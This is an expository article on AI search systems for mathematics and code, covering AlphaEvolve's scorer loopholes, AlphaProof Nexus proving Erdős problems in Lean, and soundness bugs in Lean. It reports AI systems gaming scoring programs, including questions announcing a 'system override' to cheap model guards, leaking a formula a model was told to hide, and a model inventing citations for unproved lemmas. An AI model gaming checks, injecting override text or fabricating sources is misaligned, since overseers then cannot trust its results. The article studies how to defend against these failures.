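The exploits also depended on the model. When Oved and colleagues repeated the three systems tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, all 118 winning schedules they examined included every transaction, although three winning Cloudcast solutions had incorrect reported prices. Finding no exploits with one model is therefore weak evidence that a scoring program is sound.

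### Loopholes in AlphaEvolve's mathematical runs

Georgiev and colleagues also report what they call a "cheating phenomenon". Many of their problems involve a condition that must hold at infinitely many points, such as a function being positive everywhere. A scoring program can test only finitely many, and the search sometimes found candidates that met the condition at the tested points but violated it elsewhere.

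The first problem the team tried with AlphaEvolve was to find a function that overlaps strongly with a copy of itself, however far the copy is shifted within a fixed range. The scoring program estimated the overlap by numerical integration, which calculates an area from the function's values at selected points. This estimate can be very wrong if the function varies wildly between those points. AlphaEvolve always ended up with such a function and an impossibly high score. The team says it would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, a restriction that had worked well on several related problems.

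In another case the mistake was in the mathematics of the score. The problem is to find how few triangles a graph can have for a given density of edges. AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs, each giving one point on a chart of triangle density against edge density. The scoring program joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, and a smaller area counted as better. But the true curve consists of arcs that bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on an arc runs below it, through combinations that no graph can have. AlphaEvolve placed its points where the lines cut off as much area as possible, so it scored better than the true optimum.

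The repair used a known limit on how fast the curve can rise. From each point, the new scoring program draws a flat line to the left and a line to the right that climbs three units for every unit across. The true curve can't lie above any of these lines, so the area below all of them can't be smaller than the true area. With this change, AlphaEvolve converged to the correct curve.

The team noticed the mistake because mathematicians had already solved the problem. On an open problem, a score slightly better than the old record might have passed for a discovery.

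The team took some precautions from the start. One problem was to arrange seven infinitely long cylinders so that each touches all the others. Nearly parallel cylinders may meet extremely far away, where rounding errors are large, so the scoring program counted only contacts inside a cube with sides of length 100. When the team looked for sets of points that contain no convex polygon of a given size, it rejected any set in which two points nearly coincided or three nearly lay on a line.

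Candidates can also exploit a language model inside the scoring program. In one guessing game, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that had to identify a hidden mathematical function by asking simple questions of a cheap language model that had been given the function. The model had instructions not to reveal the function, but some phrasings led it to mention the formula in its reply, and the best programs extracted the formula as quickly as possible. Georgiev and colleagues stopped the leak by restricting the model to "yes" and "no", but its answers were still often wrong when the functions or questions were complicated.

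They also tried a logic puzzle in which cheap models played three guards, some of whom lie, and the program had to find the door with a $110 prize. AlphaEvolve soon found questions that logically guarantee the prize, but these earned only $83 on average because the cheap models made mistakes. After trying clearer wording, it switched to questions that announced a system override and ordered the guard to tell the truth. This earned the full $110 every time without solving the puzzle as set.

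The triangle exploit has some bearing on the sceptic's limit. The team devised that scoring method for its own experiment, so AlphaEvolve probably did not retrieve the loophole from its training data. The exploit is still compatible with the recombination version of the limit, because the geometry is elementary.

### Defences and their costs

Rounding is the easiest weakness to measure. Suppose the scoring program for the 26 circles tolerates overlaps of up to 0.0001. Every radius can then grow by 0.00005, which adds 0.0013 to the sum. AlphaEvolve beat the old record by only about 0.0018, so most of an improvement of that size could come from the tolerance. In this case, shrinking every circle by 0.00005 before reporting the sum makes the packing valid without any tolerance.

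Exact arithmetic removes the tolerance, but it is slower. For one problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a fast scoring program using rounded numbers with a slower, more reliable one using exact fractions. Exactness can also narrow the search. To test whether a point lies precisely on a line, they restricted the points to whole-number coordinates and the lines to rational slopes, which excludes some arrangements.

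Another option is to search with an approximate score and prove the final result separately. The kissing-number runs with AlphaEvolve accepted a tiny remaining error, below about 10⁻²⁰, because a simple mathematical argument shows that an exact arrangement exists nearby. AlphaEvolve also searched for shapes in a three-dimensional version of the moving sofa problem, which asks for the largest rigid shape that can pass through a corridor with two turns. Its shape has an estimated volume of 1.84. A rigorous check proved only that the volume is at least 1.81, which is still more than the estimated 1.77 of the better of two earlier candidates.

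A scoring program should also calculate everything itself. Seddas, Shashkov and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Towards Better Codes*, follow this rule in LinCodeEvolve, a system built on ShinkaEvolve that searches for error-correcting codes. A binary linear code turns a message of k bits into a longer string of n bits. The system tries to maximise the minimum distance, which is the smallest number of positions in which the strings for two different messages differ. One of its codes turns 21 bits into 200 with a minimum distance of 77, so a receiver can correct up to 38 errors.

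LinCodeEvolve stores what a program reports about its code, but the report can't affect the score. The scoring program calculates the minimum distance exactly, and no code enters the archive without this calculation. A random search takes less computation and can show that a code is bad by finding two strings that are close together, but failing to find such a pair doesn't prove that the code is good. Seddas and colleagues also found that the model often returned the parent code unchanged, which is valid but makes no progress, so the archive keeps only one program for each distinct code. The system found seven record-breaking codes, which improve 22 entries in the standard tables, and the tables' maintainer has checked them.

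The exact calculation takes seconds for codes of this size, while the model takes minutes to write a proposal. The calculation won't stay this fast for much larger codes, because each extra message bit doubles the number of messages to check. With 20 more bits, it would take about a million times as long.

Where an exact check isn't possible, the scoring program can use hidden test cases, which play no part in the search. In *EPOCH*, Guo, Mo and colleagues (2026) did this for part of AlgoTune, a benchmark on making algorithms faster. They ran the final programs on 32 unused inputs, without any further search. During development, EPOCH had scored 0.65 on average, against 0.53 for AdaEvolve. On the hidden inputs, its average advantage was only 0.04, and on one task it trailed the baselines by an average of 0.27. The two comparisons cover different sets of tasks, so we can't attribute the whole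 difference to overfitting.

Hidden test cases lose their value if their results influence the search, because they then become part of the score. They are also only a sample, so 32 tests will probably miss a fault that appears on one input in a million.

Only a few programs need to be run again. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only when it would have become the best valid one so far, which was about six programs per run instead of 200. They recommend that systems record how much of the task each candidate completes, since storing that number would have made the re-runs unnecessary. But someone has to choose the right number to store, and a count of deliveries would not have been enough to detect Cloudcast's false prices.

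EPOCH adds rules about what evidence a result needs before the system keeps it. Each task begins with a contract that lists what the model may change, which checks apply, how much computing it may use and what kind of claim the result can support. For each candidate, the model must state why the candidate should work and propose a test that could prove this wrong. The outcome of each check is supported, refuted or unresolved, and the system does not keep unresolved candidates. Passing a test supports a claim only about the cases the test covers, so the system can't record a program's success on 1,000 inputs as a theorem about all inputs.

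Guo and colleagues tested these rules by removing them one at a time on six tasks. The full system had a normalised score of 77. The score fell to 36 without the attempts to prove candidates wrong, and to 40 without the rules for admitting results. These gaps probably look larger than they are, because the scale sets the worst version on each task to 0 and the best to 100. The experiment also measured how well the final candidates performed, not how many false results the rules kept out, so it is better evidence that the rules help the search than that they prevent false discoveries.

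## Checking candidates with a proof checker

A proof can cover infinitely many cases at once, unlike a set of tests. Checking a proof normally takes an expert, who may overlook a mistake. If the proof is written in a formal language, a proof checker such as Lean can check it instead.

### Statements and proofs as code

In Lean, definitions, theorems and proofs are all code. This is a short proof that the sum of two even numbers is even:

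```
theorem even_add_even (a b : ℕ) (ha : Even a) (hb : Even b) :
    Even (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨x, hx⟩ := ha     -- now a = x + x
  obtain ⟨y, hy⟩ := hb     -- now b = y + y
  use x + y                -- goal: a + b = (x + y) + (x + y)
  omega                    -- no goals left
```

The first two lines state that if two natural numbers a and b are even, then a + b is even. The proof starts after the word `by`, and each of its lines is a tactic, an instruction that carries out one step. Lean keeps a list of goals, which are the claims still to prove, and updates it after every tactic. The first two tactics apply the definition of "even" to a and b. The third gives x + y as half of the sum, which leaves an equation as the goal, and `omega` proves the equation by arithmetic. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

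If the third line had x instead of x + y, the goal would have been a + b = x + x, and Lean would have stopped at `omega` with an error message. A language model can use the message to correct the proof.

Lean also has a placeholder called `sorry`, which closes a goal without proving it. A file that contains `sorry` still compiles, so a mathematician or a model can first write an outline, called a proof sketch, and fill the gaps later. A finished proof can't contain `sorry`.

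Because tactics can be complicated programs with bugs, each one has to produce a proof in Lean's basic logical language. A smaller program called the kernel checks that proof, so nobody has to trust the tactics or the language model that chose them.

If the kernel works correctly and accepts a file, the theorem in the file follows from Lean's axioms. The chance that a wrong candidate passes (f in the formula for imperfect checks) is then practically zero.

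The guarantee covers only the statement in the file, which may not mean the same thing as the original problem. This kind of error is called a misformalization. The meaning of the statement also depends on the definitions around it. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, describes a file that redefines addition as multiplication. Lean then accepts a proof that 1 + 0 = 0, because the statement now means 1 × 0 = 0, and the official checking tools did not catch the change. A rejected proof is less informative than an accepted one, because the theorem may still be true.

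### The basic agent

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) reports the main test of this kind of search on open problems. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, the system tested, looks for new proofs directly in Lean. In earlier research-level work, AI systems had mostly used Lean to check arguments that people or models had already found in ordinary language.

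The user supplies a Lean file with the theorem and a `sorry` in place of its proof. As in AlphaEvolve, markers show which parts the system may change. The model can add definitions, lemmas (intermediate results) and proof steps between one pair of markers, and it chooses a value between another pair. In one optimisation problem, this value was an algorithm's schedule of step sizes, and the model searched for a schedule and a proof of the algorithm's speed at the same time. It found a schedule with a better guarantee than the published one.

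The simplest version of the system, the basic agent, runs several copies of this loop with nothing shared between them:

```
sketch = the user's file
until the budget runs out or no sorry is left:
    start a new conversation and show the model the sketch
    repeat:
        the model edits the sketch
        Lean compiles it and returns any errors
    if a sorry is left: the model adds a comment on what it learned
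    if the file compiles and the theorem is unchanged: keep the new sketch
    otherwise: go back to the old one
```

The language model is Gemini 3.1 Pro. Only the file carries over from earlier conversations, so the prompt includes an instruction to leave findings and plans there as comments. The prompt also mentions George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework.

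Each copy performs refinement by repeatedly revising one candidate in response to Lean's errors. Running many separate copies is independent sampling, and the run ends when any copy finds a proof. The basic agent has no archive.

### The full agent

One of the full agent's two additions to this loop is AlphaProof, an earlier DeepMind system that learned to prove theorems in Lean by reinforcement learning, practising on problems much as reasoning models do. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a score equivalent to a silver medal (Nature Asia, 2025).

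The language model can send AlphaProof any unproved goals in its sketch. AlphaProof tries many sequences of tactics and returns a proof, a disproof or a failure. The system inserts a proof into the sketch automatically. A disproof is also useful because it shows that the model's plan depends on a false statement. The system stores proofs and disproofs so that it can reuse them when another sketch contains exactly the same goal.

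The other addition is an archive of sketches that ten copies of the loop draw from and add to. The sketches in the archive need to be ranked, but Lean's check for whether a proof is complete gives only a yes or no, and almost every sketch fails it. Counting the remaining gaps wouldn't help much, since one gap may contain the whole difficulty.

A cheaper model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, therefore compares up to seven sketches at a time and ranks them by how promising they look. Its instructions are to prefer sketches with gaps at routine steps over sketches that leave out the key idea. The system turns these rankings into Elo ratings, like those of chess players:

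Elo = 1200 + 400 log₁₀ λ

Here λ is the sketch's estimated strength. A sketch of strength λ₁ should rank above one of strength λ₂ with probability λ₁/(λ₁ + λ₂). A lead of 400 points means ten times the strength, which gives a 91% chance of ranking higher.

To choose the next parent, the system takes the 64 sketches with the highest ratings and picks the one with the largest value of

q + 0.2 × √V / (v + 1)

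where q is the rating rescaled to run from 0 to 1, v is the number of times the system has already picked this sketch, and V is the total for all 64. Suppose V is 100. The top sketch has q = 1, and if the system has picked it nine times its value is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. A weaker sketch with q = 0.3 and one earlier pick has a value of 0.3 + 1 = 1.3, so it goes first. ShinkaEvolve's rule favours neglected candidates in a similar way. The next prompt contains the chosen sketch, two others with AlphaProof's results on them, and sometimes a random instruction, such as to try a completely new approach.

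AlphaProof Nexus uses a language model's ratings only to choose which sketches to work on. Such ratings are easy to exploit, as AlphaEvolve's runs with the guards puzzle showed, but a high rating cannot get an incomplete proof accepted. AlphaEvolve uses the same score to guide the search and to judge success, so a candidate that exploits the score misdirects the search and is also counted as a success.

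### Problem 125, from sketch to proof

The mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators posed more than 1,200 problems that Thomas Bloom has collected in an online catalogue. Problem 125 is about two sets of numbers, A and B. A contains the numbers whose base-3 form uses only the digits 0 and 1, and begins 0, 1, 3, 4, 9, 10. B is defined the same way in base 4 and begins 0, 1, 4, 5, 16, 17. The set A + B contains every sum of a number from A and a number from B. The question, open since 1996, is whether A + B has positive lower density.

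The natural density of a set is the value that its share of the numbers up to N approaches as N grows. Some sets have no natural density because this share never settles. Numbers with an odd number of digits, for example, make up 91% of the numbers up to 999 but only 9% of those up to 9,999, and the share keeps swinging between these levels. This set has a lower density of about 9% and an upper density of about 91%.

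Simplified, the Lean file for problem 125 looks like this:

```
theorem erdos_125 :
    answer(?) ↔ 0 < lowerDensity (A + B) := by
  sorry
```

The model has to replace the question mark with True or False and then prove its answer. In an example session from Tsoukalas and colleagues, it chose False and outlined a proof with four main goals. AlphaProof took ten minutes to prove three of them, which were bounds on the sizes of the sets. It failed on the fourth, which was essentially the claim that the density is zero.

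The model concluded that this step was too large and split it up. One new lemma stated that some powers of 3 and 4 are very close together, and another described the gaps in A + B at those scales. After several more edits, AlphaProof proved all six goals of the new sketch in less than three minutes.

The argument is fairly short in ordinary language. Choose a power of 3 and a power of 4 that are nearly equal, such as 3⁵ = 243 and 4⁴ = 256, and let M be the smaller one. Any number a in A is a multiple of the power of 3 plus a remainder r. Because r also uses only the digits 0 and 1, it is less than half of the power of 3. In the same way, any b in B is a multiple of the power of 4 plus a remainder s, which is less than a third of that power. Since both powers are close to M,

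a + b ≈ M(a′ + b′) + r + s, with r + s less than about M/2 + M/3 = 5M/6

where a′ is again in A and b′ is again in B.

The next step is to divide the numbers into blocks of length M. A sum a + b falls in roughly the first five-sixths of a block, and only in blocks whose position, a′ + b′, is itself in A + B. The share of numbers up to M × N that belong to A + B is therefore at most about five-sixths of the share up to N. The approximation gets worse as N grows, but there are always larger powers of 3 and 4 that are close enough to compensate. The written proof replaces five-sixths with the more cautious factor 0.99. Repeating the argument n times multiplies the share by at most 0.99ⁿ, which approaches zero, so the lower density is zero and the answer to the question is no. The proof does not determine whether the upper density is also zero.

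### Results and costs

Tsoukalas and colleagues ran the full agent on all 353 Erdős statements that contributors to Formal Conjectures, an open repository, had written in Lean by early February 2026. They allowed up to 3,000 conversations per problem. The agent solved nine, or 2.5%. After each success, experts on the team checked that the Lean statement matched the original question.

The nine results come from seven numbered problems, and two are variants of the main question. Two are parts of problem 12, which dates from 1970. A proof of the second part also settles the first, but the agent found the two proofs independently.

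The team also tried conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a public catalogue of number sequences. Gemini selected 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, leaving out famous ones, and translated its selection into Lean. A Lean upgrade made eight unusable. The agent proved 44 of the remaining 492, counting only those that a manual review found to be correctly formalised and previously unproven. The paper presents two of these in full, and Tsoukalas and colleagues think neither had received much attention. In separate work with mathematicians, the agent settled a question in algebraic geometry that had been open for about 15 years.

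The cost of a few hundred dollars per solved Erdős problem covers only the successful runs. Nobody knew in advance which nine of the 353 problems would be solved, so the team also paid for 344 failures. If every problem had cost $300, the total would have been about $106,000, or almost $12,000 per solution. The real figure may well be higher, because successful runs stop early while failed ones continue to their limit. The quoted costs also leave out AlphaProof, which added about $60 per problem.

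*Science* published the study on 8 October 2026. The Chinese news report *“深度思维”AI系统探索科研级数学问题* (张, 2026) gives the same counts for this version as the May preprint and repeats the finding that the basic agent also solved all nine Erdős problems. In *KI in der Mathematik* (Schmitt, Thom and Nikolaus, 2026), a set of expert reactions, Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich calls the work an interesting data point for May but much less relevant than the proofs that OpenAI and Anthropic released later in the year. He praises the team for publishing the proofs in both Lean and ordinary language, and notes that outsiders can't use the system.

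The low success rate is out of date too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) collects 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026, chosen as especially interesting and difficult. People or AI systems have since solved 17 of them.

### Four agents on the same nine problems

To find out which parts of AlphaProof Nexus mattered, Tsoukalas and colleagues tested four agents on the nine solved problems: the basic agent alone, with AlphaProof, with the archive, and with both (the full agent). Each agent with an archive had ten attempts per problem, and each attempt used ten copies of the loop. For the two agents without an archive, the team ran 100 separate copies and put them into groups of ten. A group counted as successful if any of its copies found a proof.

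| Problem | Basic | With AlphaProof | With archive | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12(i) | 10 of 10 | 10 | 7 | 8 |
| 12(ii) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 26 (variant) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 125 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 138 (variant) | 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| 152 | 8 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| 741(i) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 741(ii) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 846 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The basic agent solved every problem at least once, which surprised the team. They had chosen the full agent for the large run because simple loops had done poorly on competition problems. They attribute the basic agent's success to better language models and to Lean's feedback.

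The full agent was two to five times cheaper per solution than the basic agent on problems 125 and 138, but about twice as expensive on the others. Adding AlphaProof alone reduced costs on 12(ii) and 125 but made little difference on the other four problems in the main comparison. These costs again exclude failed attempts. Counting them would increase the full agent's advantage on 125, where it succeeded more often, and the basic agent's advantage on 152.

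The archive did not help by itself. The agent with an archive but no AlphaProof never solved problem 125 and never had more successes than the basic agent on any problem. In another test, the full agent with only one copy of the loop did worse than the basic setup. Tsoukalas and colleagues conclude that an archive is useful for coordinating several copies, but not for a single one. Full agents with three or six copies cost less than the one with ten on easy problems, but did no better on the hardest.

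With only ten tries each, the full agent's lead over the basic agent on problem 125, five successes to one, could be luck. The basic agent's lead on problem 152, eight successes to one, would be much less likely to arise by chance.

The proof for Problem 138 is short but was expensive to find. The van der Waerden number W(k) is the smallest N for which every colouring of 1 to N in red and blue contains k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. The agent showed that W(k + 1) is at least W(k) + k, so the gap between successive van der Waerden numbers grows without limit. The proof starts with a colouring of the first W(k) − 1 numbers that has no k equally spaced numbers of the same colour. It then adds k more numbers one at a time, colouring each one blue if red would complete k + 1 equally spaced red numbers, and red otherwise.

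This method could fail only if some new number would complete both a red pattern with spacing d and a blue pattern with spacing e. Each of those patterns must already include one of the added numbers, which keeps both d and e below k. The number that is d × e less than the new number is e steps back along the red pattern and d steps back along the blue one, so it would have to be both red and blue, which is impossible.

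The comparison doesn't show which agent would solve more of the full 353 problems, because the team ran the basic agent only on the nine that the full agent had already solved. The full agent solved problem 152 only once in ten new tries, so its original success there was probably lucky. It may have missed other problems through bad luck, and the basic agent might solve some of them.

The language model made a larger difference than the surrounding system. The basic agent solved none of the nine problems when Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro, even with 100 copies and 24 hours. Neither AlphaProof alone nor Gemini 3.0 Flash with AlphaProof as a tool solved any. Lean can reject a bad proof and locate its errors, but these models apparently never proposed a workable plan.

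### What went wrong in the failed runs

Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the top-rated sketches from a random sample of the problems that the full agent failed to solve. Often, the model had moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words, even though the prompt explicitly forbade this. These sketches looked nearly complete, but the model had made no real progress.

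In other sketches, the model left a lemma unproved and described it as an established result from the literature. The team checked and found that the model had invented these results. A reader who didn't look up the citation could easily miss this in an ordinary-language proof. In Lean, the unproved lemma remains a `sorry`, so the proof stays incomplete.

The rating model gave both kinds of sketch high ratings, even though it was instructed to penalise circular reasoning and sketches that skip the main idea. The sketches resemble scorer exploits, and they wasted computing time but produced no false theorems.

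The successes were mostly in combinatorics, number theory and convex optimisation, where Lean has a large library of existing results and problems often break into manageable parts. In May, the team thought that problems needing extensive new theory were out of reach.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Lean can't detect a misformalization because it checks the proof only against the formal statement. Two of the nine Erdős problems, 125 and 741(i), were misformalized at first. Erdős had written "density" without specifying which kind, and the formal versions used natural density.

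Problem 741(i) asks whether any set A for which A + A has positive density can be split into two parts so that the sums within each part also have positive density. The agent proved that the answer is no under natural density, where a split can fail just because the proportion of numbers that are sums does not converge. Thomas Bloom suggested that Erdős had probably meant upper density, and the agent then proved that the answer to the corrected version is yes. Both proofs were valid, but the first addressed the wrong question. On problem 125, the agent also solved the version with natural density first and then the one with lower density.

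Something similar happened with a problem by the mathematician Ben Green about whether two collections of functions are the same. The agent solved the problem for real-valued functions, but Green then explained that he had meant complex-valued ones. The agent couldn't solve that version directly. A numerical search suggested a counterexample, the team stated in Lean that this candidate was a counterexample, and the agent proved the statement.

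Misformalizations are probably more common among solved problems than among all problems, because a faulty statement is often easier to settle. Suppose 5% of the 353 Erdős statements, or about 18, were wrong, and half of those were easy to prove or disprove. They would produce nine false successes, as many as the real ones. Running the search for longer doesn't help, because the fault is in the statement and affects every attempt.

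For the OEIS conjectures, where a language model wrote the formal statements, the agent had to prove test lemmas before trying a conjecture. These lemmas state that the formal definition gives the correct first terms of the sequence. For example, one sequence counts the nonempty subsets of {1, 2, …, n} whose average is a whole number, and it begins 1, 2, 5. If the definition included the empty set by mistake, the first term would be 2 and the test would fail. Test lemmas check only the definition of the sequence, and only at a few values. The formal statement of the conjecture can still be wrong, so the team also reviewed the statements by hand.

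Other safeguards protect the statement during the search. The model may edit only between the markers, and after each conversation the system checks that the theorem hasn't changed. SafeVerify then compares the finished proof with the original file and rejects it if it uses any forbidden axioms. Lean accepts axioms without proof, so a model that could add its own could assume the result. These checks would not have caught the "density" mistake, because it was already in the original file.

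### Flaws in Lean itself

A soundness bug is a fault that lets Lean accept a proof of something false. A single one can make it possible to prove anything, because every statement follows from a contradiction. People found several of these bugs in 2026, often with the help of AI.

In July, Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to find an exploitable bug in Lean. According to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), exploiting it required running a malicious program in the same process as the kernel, and such a program already had simpler ways to cheat. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs that may be dishonest.

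A more serious bug was found days later. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n with 3n + 1. The file contained no `sorry`, but it relied on a bug in the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a small proof of a contradiction on 28 July, and the developers had a fix an hour after the report, according to the official account quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Comparator was also vulnerable to this bug.

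Running a second, independently written checker gives more protection, but both checkers can still accept the same false proof. The checker nanoda did not share the Collatz bug, but Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) explains that a proof could exploit that bug together with a different one in nanoda, as Kumar demonstrated. It also describes a false proof that both programs accepted because of the same kind of mistake. The developers believe that a third checker, Lean4Lean, would have rejected it. Lean4Lean is written in Lean, so its developers can prove things about the checker. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reports that they had proved parts of it correct and that this work exposed a soundness bug.

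Faults outside the kernel can also let false proofs through. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fault in Lean's handling of text that let a nonsensical proof of the theorem pass in every stable version up to 4.33.1. The company found it while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) lists three soundness bugs found by AI adversarial testing, along with further checks added to the kernel. In January, Hanson's *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit* (2026) showed that SafeVerify is also fallible.

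AlphaProof Nexus used Lean 4.27, which predates the fixes made from July onwards. This gives little reason to doubt its nine Erdős results, because the team also published ordinary-language proofs that mathematicians can check without Lean. An honest attempt at a proof is also unlikely to trigger one of these bugs. A search loop is more of a concern because it keeps trying until something passes, so it could find a bug as AlphaEvolve found loopholes in scoring programs.

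Some proofs are too long for people to read. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that agents from a related system, AlphaProof Code, wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the core cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal. For a proof that long, the practical options are to run several independent checkers and to have experts read the much shorter statement of what it proves.

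## Why selection in small steps can reach what one sample cannot

A verifier can accept a right answer only after the model has proposed it, so the cost of a discovery depends on how many proposals that takes. Under independent sampling, if each answer is right with chance p, the chance of at least one right answer in N tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each independent try has probability p = 0.01 of being right, the chance of at least one right answer is 63% after 100 tries and 99% after about 460. The first right answer takes 1/p tries on average.

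In principle, search can find any checkable answer. A simple program could generate every possible text in order of length and run the verifier on each one. It would eventually find any proof that Lean accepts, without using a language model. Sampling from a language model would eventually find it too, because the model gives every token some probability (though some software cuts off the unlikely ones). The sceptic's limit therefore has to be about how many tries a search needs, since a search that needs 10¹⁰⁰ tries will never finish in practice.

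### The cost of five edits

Suppose a program needs five particular edits to produce a new result, and the model makes each one independently with probability 0.01. A single answer contains all five with probability 0.01⁵, so independent sampling needs about 10¹⁰ tries, which would take about 300 years at one try per second.

Now suppose that each edit raises the score, and that the system keeps every improved program and asks the model to edit it again. Each step takes about 100 tries, so all five take about 500, or eight minutes at the same speed. (This assumes that the edits have to come in a fixed order. If any order will do, about 230 tries are enough, because at first any of the five would help.)

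The saving comes from adding the waiting times instead of multiplying them:

- all at once: 1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × 1/p₃ × 1/p₄ × 1/p₅
- step by step: 1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + 1/p₃ + 1/p₄ + 1/p₅

Scoring answers isn't enough unless the system also builds new answers from the best ones. If it drew 500 independent answers and kept the best, that answer would probably contain only one of the five edits, because the chance that any of the 500 contained two or more is about 39%.

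Some edits help only in combination, such as a new way of storing data and the code that reads it. If two of the five edits raise the score only when the model makes both at once, that step alone takes about 10,000 tries.

| Which edits raise the score | Average number of tries |
|---|---|
| Each one separately | 500 |
| Two only together, the other three separately | 10,300 |
| Three only together, the other two separately | 1,000,200 |
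| Only all five together | 10,000,000,000 |

The cost therefore depends mostly on the largest group of edits that have to come together.

Five steps is realistic for such a search. In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the logs of 121 runs by four search systems, with 100 iterations per run. The best program was typically four edits away from the starting program on programming contest problems and six on mathematics problems. Roughly one in every 17 to 25 proposals was therefore a step towards the best program. Most of the others were in branches that contributed nothing to it.

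### All-or-nothing scores

A yes-or-no verifier rejects a program with four of the five edits just as it rejects one with none. The system then has no information about which failures to build on, so the search again takes 10¹⁰ tries.

Ellis and Castro (2026), in *Don't Gamble, GAMBLe*, studied a grid puzzle whose score gives no partial credit. The program has to find a short sequence of moves that visits every empty cell and reads the same backwards. A path that misses a single cell scores 0, the same as a path that goes nowhere. They tried ten models and combinations of models with three search methods. In 286 runs, the systems produced more than 120,000 candidates, and every one scored 0. Most were serious attempts, since 93% used standard graph-search methods. Ellis and Castro recommend giving partial credit, for example for the share of cells visited. They did not test this, so the models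 might have failed even with partial credit.

Lean also either accepts or rejects a complete proof, which is why AlphaProof Nexus uses Elo ratings to rank unfinished sketches. *VERITAS* (2026) describes a way to get partial credit from Lean itself. The system first samples several complete proofs. If they all fail, it locates the errors and starts a step-by-step search from the parts that Lean verified before them. This rewards correct steps, but a correct step may still be useless for the proof. *Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (2026) states more generally that step-by-step search can need fewer samples than best-of-N when the signal at each step is informative.

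### Dead ends and lost progress

The figure of 500 tries also assumes that every improvement leads towards the goal, but real searches have many dead ends. In *Fitness Landscape of Large Language Model-Assisted Automated Algorithm Search*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mapped which programs led to which on six tasks, using models that are now old. They found many local optima with similar scores. On a task about driving a car up a hill, almost no programs had middling scores, so a search had few intermediate improvements to build on. On a task about finding a formula to fit data, tiny changes to a formula often changed its score a lot.

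A program's score is also an unreliable guide to how good a program the model can make from it. In *Contrastive Concept-Tree Search for LLM-Assisted Algorithm Discovery*, Leleu, Gunathilaka and colleagues (2026) got better results by choosing parent programs according to the ideas they contained. Most of the benefit seemed to come from learning which ideas to avoid.

Ellis and Castro saw runs reach dead ends in a task about packing shapes tightly into a rectangle, where they tended to finish at one of a few scores. The open model GPT-OSS-20B finished near 44 with all three search methods, although another system reached 82. Ellis and Castro say a model faces a "barrier" when it has no chance of producing an improvement from a given prompt. A different model may still be able to improve the result, which is a reason to use several models.

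A language model can avoid some dead ends by making several changes at once. The pair of edits in the example takes 10,000 tries only because the model makes them independently. A model that has learned to pair them might make both with probability 0.005. The pair would then take 200 tries, and the total would be back to 500. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (2025) reports a result that fits this. On a protein task in which the effect of one mutation depends strongly on the others, searches guided by language models did 59.5% to 103.8% better than a simple algorithm that changed one site at a time.

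Noisy scores can also undo progress. Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, studied searches that rescore the current program alongside its child on a small random sample at every step. A worse child sometimes wins by luck and replaces a better parent. Li started some of these searches from a very good bin-packing program. With Claude Haiku 5.5 making small edits, the program lost about 40% of its lead over a simple rule within 150 steps. A system can avoid this by storing each program with its first score, as FunSearch does, but lucky scores then stay in the archive and overstate how good the programs are.

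### The limit as a falling chance of improvement

The example gives the model the same chance of success at every step. A sceptic has good reason to question this. The first edits start from an ordinary program, much like those in the training data, while later edits start from something stranger. Let qₖ be the chance that a proposal improves a program that is already k steps from the start. The average cost of n steps is then

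1/q₀ + 1/q₁ + … + 1/qₙ₋₁

| Chance of improvement, starting at 0.01 | Tries for 5 steps | Tries for 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 500 | 2,000 |
| Halves with each step | 3,100 | About 105 million |
| Falls tenfold with each step | About 1.1 million | About 10²¹ |

The sceptic can restate the limit as a claim that q, a model's chance of making an improvement, falls quickly towards zero as the candidates move away from familiar material. On this version, search loops can find new results but get stuck a few steps beyond known ones. This version is more informative than the recombination version because we can test its prediction using search logs.

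The logs of a search contain each parent, its children and their scores. A researcher could count how often a child scores better than its parent, and group the results by how unfamiliar the parent is. The number of edits since the starting program is a rough measure of unfamiliarity. A better measure might be how low a probability the model assigns to the parent's code.

Such a count can mislead because new records become rarer even if the model's ability stays the same. Under independent sampling, for instance, the hundredth candidate has only a 1% chance of being the best so far, so it is better to compare children with their parents than with the record. Improvements also get harder to find near the best possible score, whatever the method, so the parents should have similar scores but differ in how unfamiliar they are. Finally, new ideas should be counted separately from edits that only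 adjust numbers, which can keep raising the score without producing an unfamiliar program. Pelleriti and colleagues found that these were the most common kind of edit.

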